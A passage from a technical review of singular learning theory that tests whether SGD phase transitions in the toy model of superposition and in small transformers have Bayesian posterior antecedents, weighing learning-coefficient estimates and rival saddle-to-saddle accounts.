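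On average, three of the six features would be dead from the beginning, and only one network in 64 would have none. As the live columns grow, they can make a dead output fire when it shouldn't, but the gradient then pushes that output's bias further down. Most such networks could therefore never reach the hexagon, and many would stop at a square or below it.

If the biases all start at exactly zero, however, the slope of H with respect to each bias is close to −3, so every bias rises and all six features begin as guessed features. From there, SGD can in principle store all six. Two random starts that look almost the same could therefore lead to different polygons, so comparisons between experiments have to account for how each one set its biases.

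This prediction fits the dead outputs that Neubauer and Assis found at the end of runs that started from noisy squares. Their result concerns where runs end, not the order in which a network visits the polygons from a random start.

### Other optimisers and other tasks

Adam, a widely used alternative to SGD, gives each parameter its own step size based on its recent gradients. This does not help a fully dead feature, because a zero gradient produces no step once Adam's running averages have decayed, but it could matter for a nearly dead one. With Adam's usual settings, a single tiny gradient after a long run of zero gradients can move a parameter by about 30 learning rates, whatever the gradient's size. With a learning rate of 0.001 that is 0.03, enough to raise a slightly negative bias above zero, whereas SGD's step would be tiny in proportion to the gradient. Adam could therefore produce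 transitions like the one from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon more often than SGD, but only if the update raises the bias.

If the starting columns are rotated by some angle, plain SGD follows the same path rotated by that angle. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (Shirodkar and Narayanan, 2026) points out that Adam's separate step sizes do not respect continuous symmetries of the loss. Rotating the columns is such a symmetry, so Adam's path can depend on the polygon's orientation relative to the axes.

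Shirodkar and Narayanan look for substitutes for λ̂ that take less compute, calculating them from a network's activations and gradients at one moment in training. They call a direction in parameter space "dead" when small changes along it no longer affect the model's predictions. They note that this is unrelated to a dead ReLU output, although the pentagon's unused feature provides examples of both.

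The toy model of superposition is one of their benchmarks for phase transitions. They compare the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the gradients' covariance matrix with the square of the smallest singular value of the activations. Both should approach zero near a singular minimum. The correlation between the two was highest, at about 0.84, when each feature was absent 90% of the time. This correlation measures how well the two quantities agree, so it cannot confirm or refute the rising staircase in λ̂.

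Two of their results on other tasks bear on it. The first is from a network that learns sparse parity, the task of determining whether a few hidden input bits contain an odd number of ones. Such networks can fit the training data long before they generalise to new data. Across 30 runs with SGD, λ̂ levelled off during the later stages of learning, while the activation measure fell by about seven orders of magnitude and the gradient measure by about fourteen. A network's structure can therefore change greatly while λ̂ changes little.

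In the second, they trained one-layer transformers of four different widths on modular addition, using an Adam-family optimiser. λ̂ was almost unrelated to width. Nine times as much sampling reduced the spread between repeated estimates for the same network by a factor of 1.5, but reduced the spread between networks from different random starts by a factor of only 1.05. So most of the variation in λ̂ came from the starting weights, not from a lack of sampling.

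Unlike a transformer, the toy model is small enough for Chen and colleagues to check its polygons one by one. But most of the paths in their first experiment appear in only one run, and the researchers chose the starting points to make transitions visible. The order of the plateaus is well supported for runs that begin near a square. How often a network gets near a square from a random start, and whether λ̂ rises on the way, depends on choices about the start and the optimiser that their experiments did not vary.

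## Does every transition in SGD correspond to one in the posterior?

Based on the published numbers, six of the eight transitions Chen and colleagues saw in training have a counterpart in the posterior, and the other two are too uncertain to classify. These matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because almost any move to lower loss between two of the known polygons would pass the same test. A rival theory of training also predicts rising complexity without using a posterior.

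### The hypothesis

Under the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, every transition in SGD training should have a matching transition in the posterior, possibly only a local one, at some sample size. The reverse need not hold.

Chen and colleagues say that there is no necessary relation between transitions in SGD and transitions in the posterior, although critical points of the loss organise both processes. SLT places the phases of the posterior at singular points of the loss, and in nonlinear dynamics the critical points of a surface generally shape the paths that run down it. But two processes can share critical points and still move between them differently.

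Without constants, the equation for the critical sample size is n/log n = −Δλ/ΔL, where ΔL is negative because SGD lowers the loss. If λ falls too, there is no solution, because β is both simpler and more accurate than α. If λ rises, Chen and colleagues say that there is exactly one solution. Ignoring constants, the hypothesis therefore amounts to the claim that λ rises every time SGD makes a jump.

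λ has to rise by at least e (about 2.72) times the drop in loss, because n/log n is never less than e for n above 1. One of the eight transitions does not meet this condition.

The converse of the hypothesis, that every transition in the posterior corresponds to one in SGD, is false, or at least unsupported. The posterior shifts from the pentagon to the hexagon at around 600 examples, but no training run made that transition.

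The posterior at the training sample size doesn't reliably predict SGD's transitions. With the 1,000 examples that SGD trained on, the formula gives the hexagon 1,700 times the pentagon's weight, yet SGD stays at the pentagon. It gives the pentagon about 30 times the weight of the 5⁺-gon, yet SGD sometimes goes from the pentagon to the 5⁺-gon. Neither case contradicts the hypothesis, which requires only a swap at some n, and the pentagon and the 5⁺-gon swap at about 1,600.

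### The test, transition by transition

Chen and colleagues work through one case in numbers, the move from the 4⁺-gon to the pentagon. The loss falls by 0.03543, they take λ to rise by 2, and the prior adds 1.6207 to the pentagon's free energy relative to the square's. The equation is

0.03543 n = 2 log n + 1.6207,

and its solution is n ≈ 380. Without the prior term it is about 327.

They do not say where the 2 comes from. It may be rounded from 1.94, the difference between their estimates of 7.705 for the pentagon and 5.761 for the 4⁺-gon. But elsewhere in the same analysis they use the exact coefficient wherever they have one, and the pentagon's is 7. Using 7 reduces the rise to 1.239 and the critical size to about 237. The choice between two reasonable values for one coefficient changes the critical size by more than a third, although the swap exists either way.

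For the other transitions, Chen and colleagues plot the free energy curves and look for a crossing. The table shows the results of solving the same equation for all eight transitions, using the paper's losses and prior constants, the exact coefficients for the 5-gon and the 5⁺-gon, and the sampling estimates for the squares.

| Transition | Rise in λ | Critical size | Critical size without constants |
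|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | 0.07 | 14 | none |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ | 0.20 | 23 | 9 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ | 0.80 | 82 | 69 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 0.90 | 94 | 81 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ | 1.66 | 190 | 177 |
| 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 1.90 | 222 | 209 |
| 4⁺ → 5 | 1.24 | 237 | 182 |
| 5 → 5⁺ | 1.50 | 1,593 | 1,593 |

These sizes use the whole population loss in the exponent, as Chen and colleagues' calculation does. Restoring the missing factor of ½ more than doubles each size (the published 380 becomes about 850), but every crossing still occurs.

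Chen and colleagues call the first two rows inconclusive. Those swaps would happen at so few examples that small changes in the coefficients or constants could create or remove them. For the move from the 4⁺⁻⁻⁻-gon to the 4⁻⁻-gon, shifting each estimate by one standard deviation puts the crossing anywhere between about 1 and 210 examples. There is also no reason to expect a large-n formula to hold for 14 examples and 18 parameters. The rows at 82 and 94 are not much more reliable, although Chen and colleagues count them as having antecedents.

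In each run with two transitions, the one that came first in training also has the smaller critical size (23 then 94, 82 then 222, and 190 then 237). This favours the hypothesis, because the definition of a dynamical transition doesn't require it. The last pair is close, as Chen and colleagues also note, and most of its gap comes from the prior constants. Without them, the critical sizes are 177 and 182.

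### Why the test is easy to pass

The eighteen known families of critical points form 153 pairs, and in 151 of them the family with the lower loss has the higher estimated coefficient λ̂. The exceptions are the steps from the 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻-gon to the 4⁻⁻-gon and from the 5⁺-gon to the hexagon, and in the second case the exact coefficients are equal. So if SGD had jumped between known polygons at random, subject only to lowering the loss, λ̂ would almost certainly have risen every time. We therefore learn little about SGD in particular from λ̂ rising in all eight transitions.

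The SGD transitions do provide some information about the landscape. If one critical point had both the lowest loss and the lowest complexity, it would dominate the posterior at every sample size, leaving the theory little to explain. In the toy model, critical points with lower loss do seem to have higher complexity, although the estimator's bias at the high-loss squares exaggerates the pattern.

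The case that Chen and colleagues work out numerically is also the one most vulnerable to error. If the volume count of directions is right, λ falls by 1 on this step, and the equation's only crossing is at about n = 4, which is effectively no crossing. The hypothesis would then fail or be vacuous for the four of the eight plotted runs that make this transition.

However, the limiting exponent λ may be the wrong number to use. A swap at a few hundred examples depends on the volume of good parameters at the scale that a few hundred examples can resolve. The sampler behind the published estimates used 5,000 examples at a reduced weight, equivalent to about 587 at full weight, which is close to the right scale. Its estimates would be more relevant than the exact λ if the chains had time to spread out, but at the squares the chains probably did not. The sampled posterior for five features moves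 from the square to the pentagon as n grows, which gives some independent support for a swap.

### Objections to the hypothesis

The posterior changes because it receives more data, whereas SGD in the toy model keeps reusing the same 1,000 examples. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* tries to match sample size to training time by counting the data the learner has seen, which gives n = B·S after S steps with batch size B. This is reasonable in reinforcement learning, where the agent keeps gathering fresh experience. It fails in the toy model, because SGD sees all 1,000 examples in its first 50 steps. Every critical size in the table except the last would fall within that first pass through the data, but the plateaus last long enough to show up in measurements taken 30 passes apart. Only the order of the transitions can be compared, and the hypothesis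 doesn't predict when any of them should happen.

**Some of the starting points may not be minima.** The local free energy formula requires the lowest loss in a region to be at an interior point. But the loss slopes downhill from a 4⁺⁺⁻-gon whose silent column is short, so a region around it has its lowest loss on the edge. One can still integrate the posterior over that region and ask when its share falls below another region's, but the λ log n term no longer applies, so the sign argument no longer holds.

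The case for the 4⁺-gon is stronger, because a small rise in the loss separates it from the pentagon. But at n = 380, the predicted critical size, the posterior density at the top of that rise is still about half the density at the 4⁺-gon, so the posterior hardly separates the two phases. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning*, whose proof of the formula also covers supervised learning, points out that one of the formula's conditions, relative finite variance, holds automatically at a global minimum under the paper's main assumption but has to be checked at any other degenerate minimum. All the plateaus in the table have a higher loss than the hexagon, so none of them is a global minimum.

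**The prior can create or remove an antecedent.** The posterior depends on a prior, which plain SGD does not have. The same reinforcement learning paper notes that changing the prior can delay a Bayesian transition or eliminate it. In the first row of the table, the crossing at 14 examples exists only because a standard normal prior penalises the extra stored column. With a prior ten times wider, the same recipe gives a penalty a hundred times smaller and the crossing disappears, while SGD's path does not change. The antecedents at larger n are less sensitive to the prior, but the hypothesis still lacks the rule it needs for choosing one.

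**The evidence comes from one small model** with six features and two dimensions, trained at one learning rate. Of the eight kinds of transition, five appear in only one plotted run each and one appears in none. Researchers have seen λ̂ rise during training in larger networks, including transformers, but they lack the list of critical points needed to compute a crossing there.

### Rising complexity without a posterior

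Researchers have long understood the loss surface of the toy model without the ReLU. It has one global minimum, apart from symmetries, and a series of saddles below the starting point, each with lower loss than the last. Deep linear networks have a similar surface. Chen and colleagues summarise work by Andrew Saxe and others showing that such a network learns the singular values of its target (the strengths of the target's independent components) at separate times, the largest first. Arthur Jacot and others named this pattern "saddle-to-saddle" dynamics. Complexity rises at each step because each new component adds one to the rank of the map the network computes.

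The smallest case has two weights, a and b, whose product should match a component of strength s. The loss is (s − ab)²/2, which has a saddle at a = b = 0. From a small start, both weights grow like e^(st), so a strong component escapes the saddle sooner than a weak one. If the weights start at 0.001, a component of strength 0.1 reaches half its final size at time 58, and one of strength 0.02 does so at time 248. When a network learns both, its loss plateaus, drops, plateaus again and drops again.

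In the posterior for the same problem, the components appear in the same order. With a standard normal prior and unit noise, the most probable product ab is zero until n = 1/s and equals s − 1/n after that, so the strong component becomes nonzero at 10 examples and the weak one at 50. The two accounts may be so hard to tell apart because, in the linear case, s sets both the speed of escape and the amount of data needed.

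But the posterior does not jump here. The most probable product moves away from zero continuously, and two separate peaks do not compete at any sample size because the origin is a saddle, not a minimum. The initial weights also affect training but not the posterior. If they start at 0.01 instead of 0.001, the training times fall to about 35 and 132, while the sample sizes stay at 10 and 50.

Results for networks with nonlinear units support the same conclusion. Abbe, Boix Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, study target functions that depend on only a few of d input variables. They define the "leap" of a function as the largest number of new variables that must be learned at once. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1 because each term adds one new variable, while x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3. They conjecture that training time grows as d raised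 to the leap, or as d² if the leap is smaller than 2. They prove a version of this for some functions and two-layer networks, where training moves from saddle to saddle as the network learns the relevant variables. For deep ReLU networks, *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* shows that the best escape direction from the origin is nearly low-rank in the deeper layers. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value exceeds the others by a factor of at least ℓ^(1/4), which is 2 in layer 16.

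Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, offer a general mechanism. It applies to any layer that adds up the outputs of similar units, whether these are neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads, and it has three parts:

1. Any critical point of a narrow network is also a critical point of a wider one, for example with the extra unit's weights at zero. These embedded points are often saddles.
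2. If two units have identical weights, their gradients are identical too, so they stay identical. A wide network in this state computes only what a narrower one could, and gradient descent alone never takes it out of that state.
3. Near a saddle, some directions or units grow much faster than others. The network therefore leaves along a path that uses roughly one more unit, and it ends up near the next saddle.

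For linear networks, Zhang and colleagues calculate the strength of the separation in the third part. If the weights start at size ε and the two largest singular values are s₁ and s₂, then by the time the leading direction reaches a size of about 1, the next has reached only about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). With ε = 0.001 and s₂ half of s₁, that is about 0.03. In networks that are quadratic in their first-layer weights, the separation is between units and comes from the random initialization. Zhang and colleagues prove that the embedded points and the paths between them exist, but their argument that training follows those paths is partly heuristic.

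### Where the two accounts disagree

Chen and colleagues suggest that SLT's internal model selection could give the work on linear networks a firmer foundation. That work tends to define complexity in whatever way suits the problem, while λ is defined for any network. The two accounts still differ on several points.

Zhang and colleagues measure complexity by counting effective units. In the toy model the hidden units are the two compressed dimensions, and the 4⁺-gon, the pentagon and the 5⁺-gon all use both, so the count stays at 2 through transitions that each raise λ̂ by about 2. Their theorems also assume separate weights for reading and writing, whereas the toy model uses the same matrix for both. Their account would have to be extended to count stored features before it applied to these polygons.

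Their idea of embedded points carries over. The pentagon with one dead feature is the critical point of a five-feature network embedded in a six-feature one. But here the embedded point is a local minimum rather than a saddle, so training cannot escape it.

The accounts also disagree about which transitions are possible. If we ignore the constants, the antecedent hypothesis rules out any jump in which the loss and λ both fall. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics allows such jumps, because the direction of escape depends on local slopes and not on the volume of good parameters at the destination. The step from the 4⁺-gon to the pentagon may be one of these jumps, so an exact treatment of the square's coefficient matters.

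Finally, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the initial weights and the data distribution affect the number and length of plateaus, and they point out that the same network can learn smoothly, with no plateaus, from different initial weights. The hypothesis allows for smooth runs, because it applies only when a transition occurs. But the posterior does not depend on the initial weights, so the hypothesis cannot explain why changing their scale should make plateaus appear or disappear.

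### Attempts to connect SGD with the posterior

Lakkapragada tested whether free energy predicts how long a transition takes. The model is the Arrhenius law of chemistry, in which the time for a reaction grows exponentially with the energy barrier in its way. Lakkapragada's version is

time from i to j ∝ exp(β_eff · (Fᵢ − Fⱼ)),

where Fᵢ and Fⱼ are the free energies at two moments in training and β_eff is a constant that depends on settings such as the learning rate.

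The first test used grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later starts to answer correctly on new data. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53, using 40% of all possible sums as training data, and 168 of them grokked. A line fitted to the logarithm of the delay against the free energy difference sloped consistently downward, but its R² was low, so it explained little of the variation between runs.

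The second test used 60 toy models of superposition, each trained for 4,500 steps. Any stretch of the smoothed loss curve that accounted for at least 10% of the total drop in loss counted as a transition. This time the line sloped upwards, but it sloped downwards when a cruder method was used to find transitions. Lakkapragada calls the toy-model result inconclusive.

The set-up has two problems besides the noise. As printed, the formula predicts an upward slope if β_eff is positive, yet Lakkapragada counts the downward slope for grokking as support, so a sign is wrong somewhere. The chemical law also depends on the height of the barrier, whereas this version uses the difference in free energy between the start and end states. These can be very different. At 1,000 examples the hexagon's free energy is 7.4 lower than the pentagon's, but SGD still does not move from the pentagon to the hexagon.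 Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating the barrier as future work.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) argue in *Almost Bayesian* that, late in training, SGD moves like a particle diffusing through porous rock. Where low-loss parameters take up a lot of volume, the weights get caught in dead ends and move slowly. The distance travelled grows as t^(d/2λ), where t is training time and d, the "spectral dimension", describes how much of the available volume SGD reaches. From this they derive a steady state in which the probability of a parameter is proportional to exp(−L/D), where D is a diffusion coefficient that depends on λ. The Bayesian likelihood for m examples, exp(−mL), has the same form but penalises loss with a different strength. In this picture, SGD samples from a posterior at a different temperature, adjusted for which regions it can reach.

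They tested the result on many identical small networks trained to separate two interlocking half-moons of points. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared the share of SGD runs in each cluster with the share of samples from an approximate posterior. One cluster had a much larger share of the SGD runs than of the posterior samples, but after the temperature correction the shares nearly matched, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) of 0.009. The correction includes a length scale that they chose by fitting the theory to the distribution of SGD solutions, so some of the agreement comes from the fit.

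They also fitted the power law for distance travelled to six larger models, with an R² of at least 0.98 each time. For the three image models, the fitted exponent is at most 0.004, so ten times as much training moves the weights at most about 1% further, and almost any theory could describe a curve that flat.

The main limitation for the antecedent hypothesis is that Hennick and De Baerdemacker's steady state applies within a region where λ is roughly constant, whereas a transition is between regions with different λ. They also assume that SGD reaches an approximate steady state, and their result on escape times assumes equal diffusion in all degenerate directions. At the toy model's pentagon, SGD has no noise in the dead feature's three directions, so it never explores the flat region that gives the pentagon its low λ.

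*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a Bayesian theory of how attention heads learn to copy earlier parts of a text, describes this problem in terms of the order of two limits, infinite training time and zero noise. Gradient descent with a little random noise reaches the posterior's preferred solution if it runs forever before the noise is reduced to zero, but it can stay stuck in a local minimum if the noise is removed first. In the paper's experiments, the theory agrees with networks trained by Adam only because the procedure filters out the runs that got stuck. A similar filter on the toy model would discard every run that ended at a pentagon.

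*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies noisy motion along the set of lowest-loss parameters, for small learning rates on a fixed dataset. It starts from the contrast between a posterior, which concentrates on the most singular part of that set, and SGD, which searches locally. Its results require an analytic loss, and it says that networks with non-analytic activations would need a separate theory. The toy model uses ReLU, which is non-analytic.

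*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) avoids the question of time by comparing networks trained to the end on datasets of different sizes. It treats learning as compression, where the best model minimizes the length of its own description plus that of the data given the model. More data justifies a longer model, much as the term nL eventually outweighs λ log n. The theory predicts that learners move from simple shortcuts to more complex features as the dataset grows, and on a partly synthetic benchmark the trained networks followed the same sequence of solutions as an ideal compressor. This supports the Bayesian picture of what networks learn as a function of n. But the antecedent hypothesis concerns a single run on a fixed dataset, and these results don't show whether such a run passes through the same sequence.

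## What does the toy model show about larger networks?

Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior of an 18-parameter network and saw it shift from the pentagon to the hexagon. The transformer studies below tracked the estimated learning coefficient λ̂ during training instead of sampling a whole posterior, so their evidence for the same theory is indirect. In several stages λ̂ fell, although it would have risen under the toy model's pattern.

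### What the toy model had that larger networks lack

Chen and colleagues had a formula for the population loss and could solve for its critical points, where the slope is zero. For a transformer, the type of network used in modern language models, researchers can only average the loss over a sample of data. They can use that average to tell which of two checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) is better, but not to find the critical points. The loss also has a slightly different form. A language model predicts every token (a word or part of a word) in a text, so its errors within one text are not independent, while the definition of λ assumes independent examples. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two forms of the loss on a small transformer. The order of the checkpoints by λ̂ was the same for both,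 and the values were close at every checkpoint except the final one.

For the toy model, Chen and colleagues also had a catalogue of critical points, so they could assign each posterior sample to a phase and name the phases at both ends of each transition. Hoogland and colleagues instead divide training into stages where the curve of λ̂ flattens. The boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the smoothing, how close to zero a slope must be to count as flat, and whether training time is measured in steps or log steps. A flat stretch of λ̂ does not identify a critical point, so the stages have no known phases at their ends.

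For larger networks, sampling estimates replace exact values of λ, and they describe the loss on a much coarser scale. The product nβ, which sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss, was 587 in the toy model. Hoogland and colleagues used about 22 for their language model, although the standard choice for its million lines of text would be about 72,000. A larger value would have required smaller steps and longer chains. With nβ = 22, the sampler visits weights whose loss is well above that of the checkpoint, so λ̂ describes a wide neighbourhood rather than the limit that defines λ. Two solutions ranked by λ̂ at this scale could rank in the opposite order at the scale that matters for a posterior with millions of examples.

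The posterior is the hardest part of the toy model analysis to reproduce in larger networks. *Quenched Ensemble Sampling* (2026) presents a method for scanning a posterior for phase transitions and tests it on networks with 528 to 1,280 parameters, using 1,000 chains. Hoogland and colleagues' language model has about 3 million parameters. Depth can make sampling misleading even when a network is small enough to sample. In *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026), chains for networks with more than five layers settled into a state that looked like equilibrium, then dropped to different loss minima and never returned. With some algorithms this took up to millions of updates, longer than many sampling experiments run. A researcher who stopped too early would have measured the wrong phase, with no sign of the problem in the loss curve.

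Most work on larger networks therefore samples only near one checkpoint, with a penalty that keeps the chain close to it. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) calls the resulting distribution a "local Bayesian model" and uses it to study the network's behaviour. Sampling locally avoids having to cross between distant regions, but it gives up the comparison of their total posterior weights, which defines a Bayesian phase transition.

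The toy model's loss plateaus matched calculated levels, so Chen and colleagues knew they were estimating λ̂ at a real critical point. A transformer checkpoint is usually not a minimum, and a chain that starts there can drift to lower loss. Hoogland and colleagues hold their language model's chains in place with a penalty of γ = 100, against γ = 1 in the toy model's training runs, and get stable estimates. They say it is an open problem why the estimates are stable. One possibility they raise is that the estimator describes a different loss surface, on which the current weights are at a critical point. If so, λ̂ would not be the λ in the free energy formula for the actual loss.

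### Polygons and general claims

In 2023, members of the team behind the toy model paper divided its claims into "mechanistic" ones, which concern only this network, and "thermodynamic" ones, which they expect to hold for learning machines in general.

| About the toy model | About learning in general |
|---|---|
| Regular polygons are critical points | The posterior concentrates near critical points |
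| SGD forms increasingly complex polygons | SGD and Bayesian learning both proceed by phase transitions |
| A square can become a pentagon during training | Transitions of both kinds lower the free energy |
| Polygons with higher loss mostly have lower complexity | The loss and complexity of phases are related |

Chen et al. do not expect polygons in other networks. The first general claim follows from Watanabe's theory, under its conditions, and the toy model only illustrates it. The third has a counterexample in the toy model, where SGD's move from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon raises the free energy at the sample size used in training. The claim could still hold for some other n.

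Evidence from transformers bears mainly on the second and fourth claims. In 2023, Daniel Murfet, one of the toy model paper's co-authors, wrote that nobody had yet established Bayesian phase transitions in networks beyond toy ones, though he was reasonably confident that they exist. He argued that, at large enough sample sizes, the only real requirement for a drop in the loss to have a Bayesian transition behind it is that λ be higher after the drop than before. Researchers can estimate λ in networks too large for posterior sampling, so a rise in the estimate, λ̂, would be evidence of a Bayesian transition.

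The argument holds only if there is a phase at each end of the drop and λ̂ ranks the two phases correctly. Researchers could at least partly check both conditions in the toy model, but they have to assume them in a transformer.

### Stages in two transformers

Hoogland and colleagues trained two transformers and estimated λ̂ throughout training. The first is a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. The second has about 50,000 parameters and learns linear regression "in context". Each input is a series of example pairs (x, y) that follow a hidden linear rule, and the network has to infer the rule from the earlier pairs to predict the next y. They used the curve of λ̂ to divide each network's training into five stages, then looked for changes in the network that matched those stages.

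| Network | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Starts to use word position, and learns common short phrases |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer attention heads begin to look at the previous token; λ̂ falls |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer heads learn to find an earlier copy of the current token |
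| Language | after 17,000 | Nothing found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns to predict about zero whatever the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer the rule from the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; λ̂ falls |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | The same, as weights collapse in more parts of the network; λ̂ falls |
| Regression | after 320,000 | Nothing found |

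Across five random seeds, the language model went through its first four stages every time, and the regression model went through all five of its stages. The stages are easier to see in λ̂ than in the curvature of the loss, since the largest curvature and the total curvature showed only one of the regression model's four boundaries.

The matches are less conclusive than the table suggests, because Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes after they had drawn the stage boundaries. A network that is still learning will change in some way over almost any interval of thousands of steps. They do report that they found no changes in two of the stages, and they say that a causal link between λ̂ and the network's structure has yet to be shown.

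The stages also differ from the toy model's transitions, which began and ended where the loss curve was flat. In the language model, the boundaries are not clearly visible in the loss, and Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be gradual. They use the posterior only as an analogy to justify dividing training at plateaus in λ̂. The experiments therefore show that λ̂ changes when a transformer's structure does, but not that the posterior would change in the same way at any sample size.

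The regression model's third and fourth stages fit the theory least well. Many weights in its normalisation layers, which rescale the activations, go to zero. The output then no longer depends on many other parameters, and Hoogland and colleagues think this explains part of the fall in λ̂. Silencing a vertex of the square in the toy model also lowers λ̂, but the toy model loses a stored feature, whereas the regression model's predictions on typical inputs keep improving as λ̂ falls.

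### From a general rule to memorised tasks

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a case with two known solutions, which is the nearest thing to a pair of polygons in a transformer. Each sequence has 16 pairs, and its hidden rule is one of M fixed vectors of eight numbers. A network can do well in two ways:

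- The memorising solution averages the M known rules, giving most weight to those that explain the examples so far. It has the lowest possible loss for the training data but does badly on new rules.
- Ridge regression, a standard method of fitting a line with a penalty on large coefficients, ignores the list of rules. Its loss is slightly higher, but it works equally well on new ones.

They trained 24 two-layer transformers, each with 2.65 million parameters and the same initial weights. The number of training rules ranged from 1 to 32,768, and one network had an unlimited supply. They tracked the loss on new rules and compared each network's predictions with those of the two ideal solutions. Their explanation uses the free energy formula, with training time in place of sample size.

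| Number of rules | Memorising solution compared with ridge | Expected path | Observed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Much lower loss, lower λ | Straight to memorising | 1 to 4 rules |
| Intermediate | Lower loss, higher λ | Ridge first, then memorising | 16 to 128 rules |
| High | Slightly lower loss, much higher λ | Ridge, with no later change | 362 rules or more |

Networks with 6 or 8 rules dipped partway towards ridge, and those with 182 or 256 ended up between the two solutions. In the middle group, the loss on new rules fell towards the ridge level and then rose again as the networks memorised. This turning point came later with more rules, at about 2,600 steps for 16 rules and 14,700 for 128.

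Carroll and colleagues then checked both parts of the explanation. The loss gap between the ideal solutions shrinks as the number of rules grows. The λ̂ of the trained networks rises with the number of rules and passes that of the ridge network at about the point where the detour through ridge begins. Together these results match the predicted trade-off. Unlike the toy model's squares, the two solutions also have independent descriptions of what they compute.

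The measurement of λ̂ has three weaknesses. First, the value for ridge comes from a network trained on unlimited rules, but λ depends on the loss surface, which is different for 32 rules. Nobody measured the complexity of the ridge solution on the surface where the two solutions compete. Second, the λ̂ of the memorising networks stops rising once there are more than 32 rules, which Carroll and colleagues did not expect. Third, the chains for the final checkpoints of networks trained on few rules had not converged, so the values for the memorising solution at small M are the least reliable.

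Within single runs, λ̂ jumps in some networks in the lower part of the middle group at about the moment they turn away from ridge, as the theory predicts. The jump is weak or missing in those with more rules. In all the networks, λ̂ also falls late in training, similar to the fall Hoogland and colleagues found, and this fall may hide a smaller rise.

This set-up would allow a test of timing that the toy model did not. SGD in the toy model reuses 1,000 examples, but these transformers see 1,024 new sequences at every step, so the number of steps can be converted directly into a sample size. The turn at 14,700 steps corresponds to about 15 million sequences. Ignoring constants, a swap at that sample size needs λ to rise by about 900,000 for every unit of loss removed, or 9,000 for a drop of 0.01. Carroll and colleagues apply the formula only to the direction of change and do not compare it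 with the timing.

The analogy fails for 362 rules or more, where the transformers stayed at ridge. The memorising solution has lower loss for any finite number of rules, so a Bayesian learner would eventually switch to it if the network can represent it well enough. Carroll and colleagues consider four explanations without reaching a conclusion. The network may have limited capacity, it may have trained too little, it may have lost its ability to change once its weights collapsed, or training may really differ from Bayesian inference. Too little training looks unlikely, because near the threshold the networks come closest to ridge long before the end of the run. SGD similarly fails to move from pentagon to hexagon in the toy model, but there the loss formula explains why it gets stuck.

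### Modular addition

Murfet called Bayesian transitions unestablished, but he thought one case, networks that learn to add numbers modulo p, provided evidence for them. These networks often grok, moving from memorised sums to a general method.

*Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023), a weekend project, estimated λ̂ for one-layer networks. Lakkapragada reports that it found λ̂ grows in proportion to the modulus p in networks that generalise. Lakkapragada also studied autoencoders that compress 100 numbers through a narrow middle layer, and found that λ̂ grew in proportion to the number of independent directions in the data (R² = 0.998). Both results suggest that λ̂ tracks the difficulty of a task. But they compare trained networks on different tasks, so they aren't direct evidence about transitions, which are changes between two solutions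 to the same task.

A commenter on Panickssery and Vaintrob's post questioned what λ̂ shows during a single run, because they could not tell from the first five to ten checkpoints where the network began to generalise. λ̂ rose more steeply around then, but the falling training loss could explain that.

The theoretical argument in this case also suggests that complexity falls. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) compares the two solutions by counting parameters. Memorising needs a number proportional to p², about one for each possible sum, while the general method, which uses waves of different frequencies, needs a number proportional to p. For p = 53, these are 2,809 and 53, up to constant factors. The paper concludes that λ is far lower for the general solution and describes this result as rigorous, but it also acknowledges that the true λ can be much smaller than half the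 parameter count. Its sharp transition is not an independent test of the theory either, because its model includes an explicit penalty that favours sparse solutions.

A side experiment by Lakkapragada shows that such counts can be misleading. On a task of fitting sine waves, a wide ReLU network, chosen as the memorising solution, had a lower λ̂ than a linear model built from the right frequencies. The larger network was simpler by this measure, although λ̂ values are not strictly comparable across different architectures.

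Neither the estimates nor the counts locate a point where the posterior switches from one solution to another. Finding one would require λ and the constants for both a memorising and a generalising solution in the same network, trained on the same data.

### What a falling λ̂ would mean

If training moves from phase α to phase β and both the loss and the learning coefficient λ fall, the transition has no Bayesian antecedent unless the constant terms in the free energy produce one. Both fall in the regression transformer's third and fourth stages, so, taken at face value, these stages are counterexamples to the hypothesis that dynamical transitions have Bayesian antecedents.

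If the loss stays the same and only λ falls, the posterior also moves towards β, though slowly. Levine notes that among parameters that fit equally well, the share of posterior probability near those with the smallest λ grows with n. If λ is lower by 10, each doubling of the data multiplies the odds of β over α by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. The posterior can switch from α to β only if α starts ahead, and only the constants can put α ahead. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about grokking, where the general solution fits the training data no better than the memorised one.

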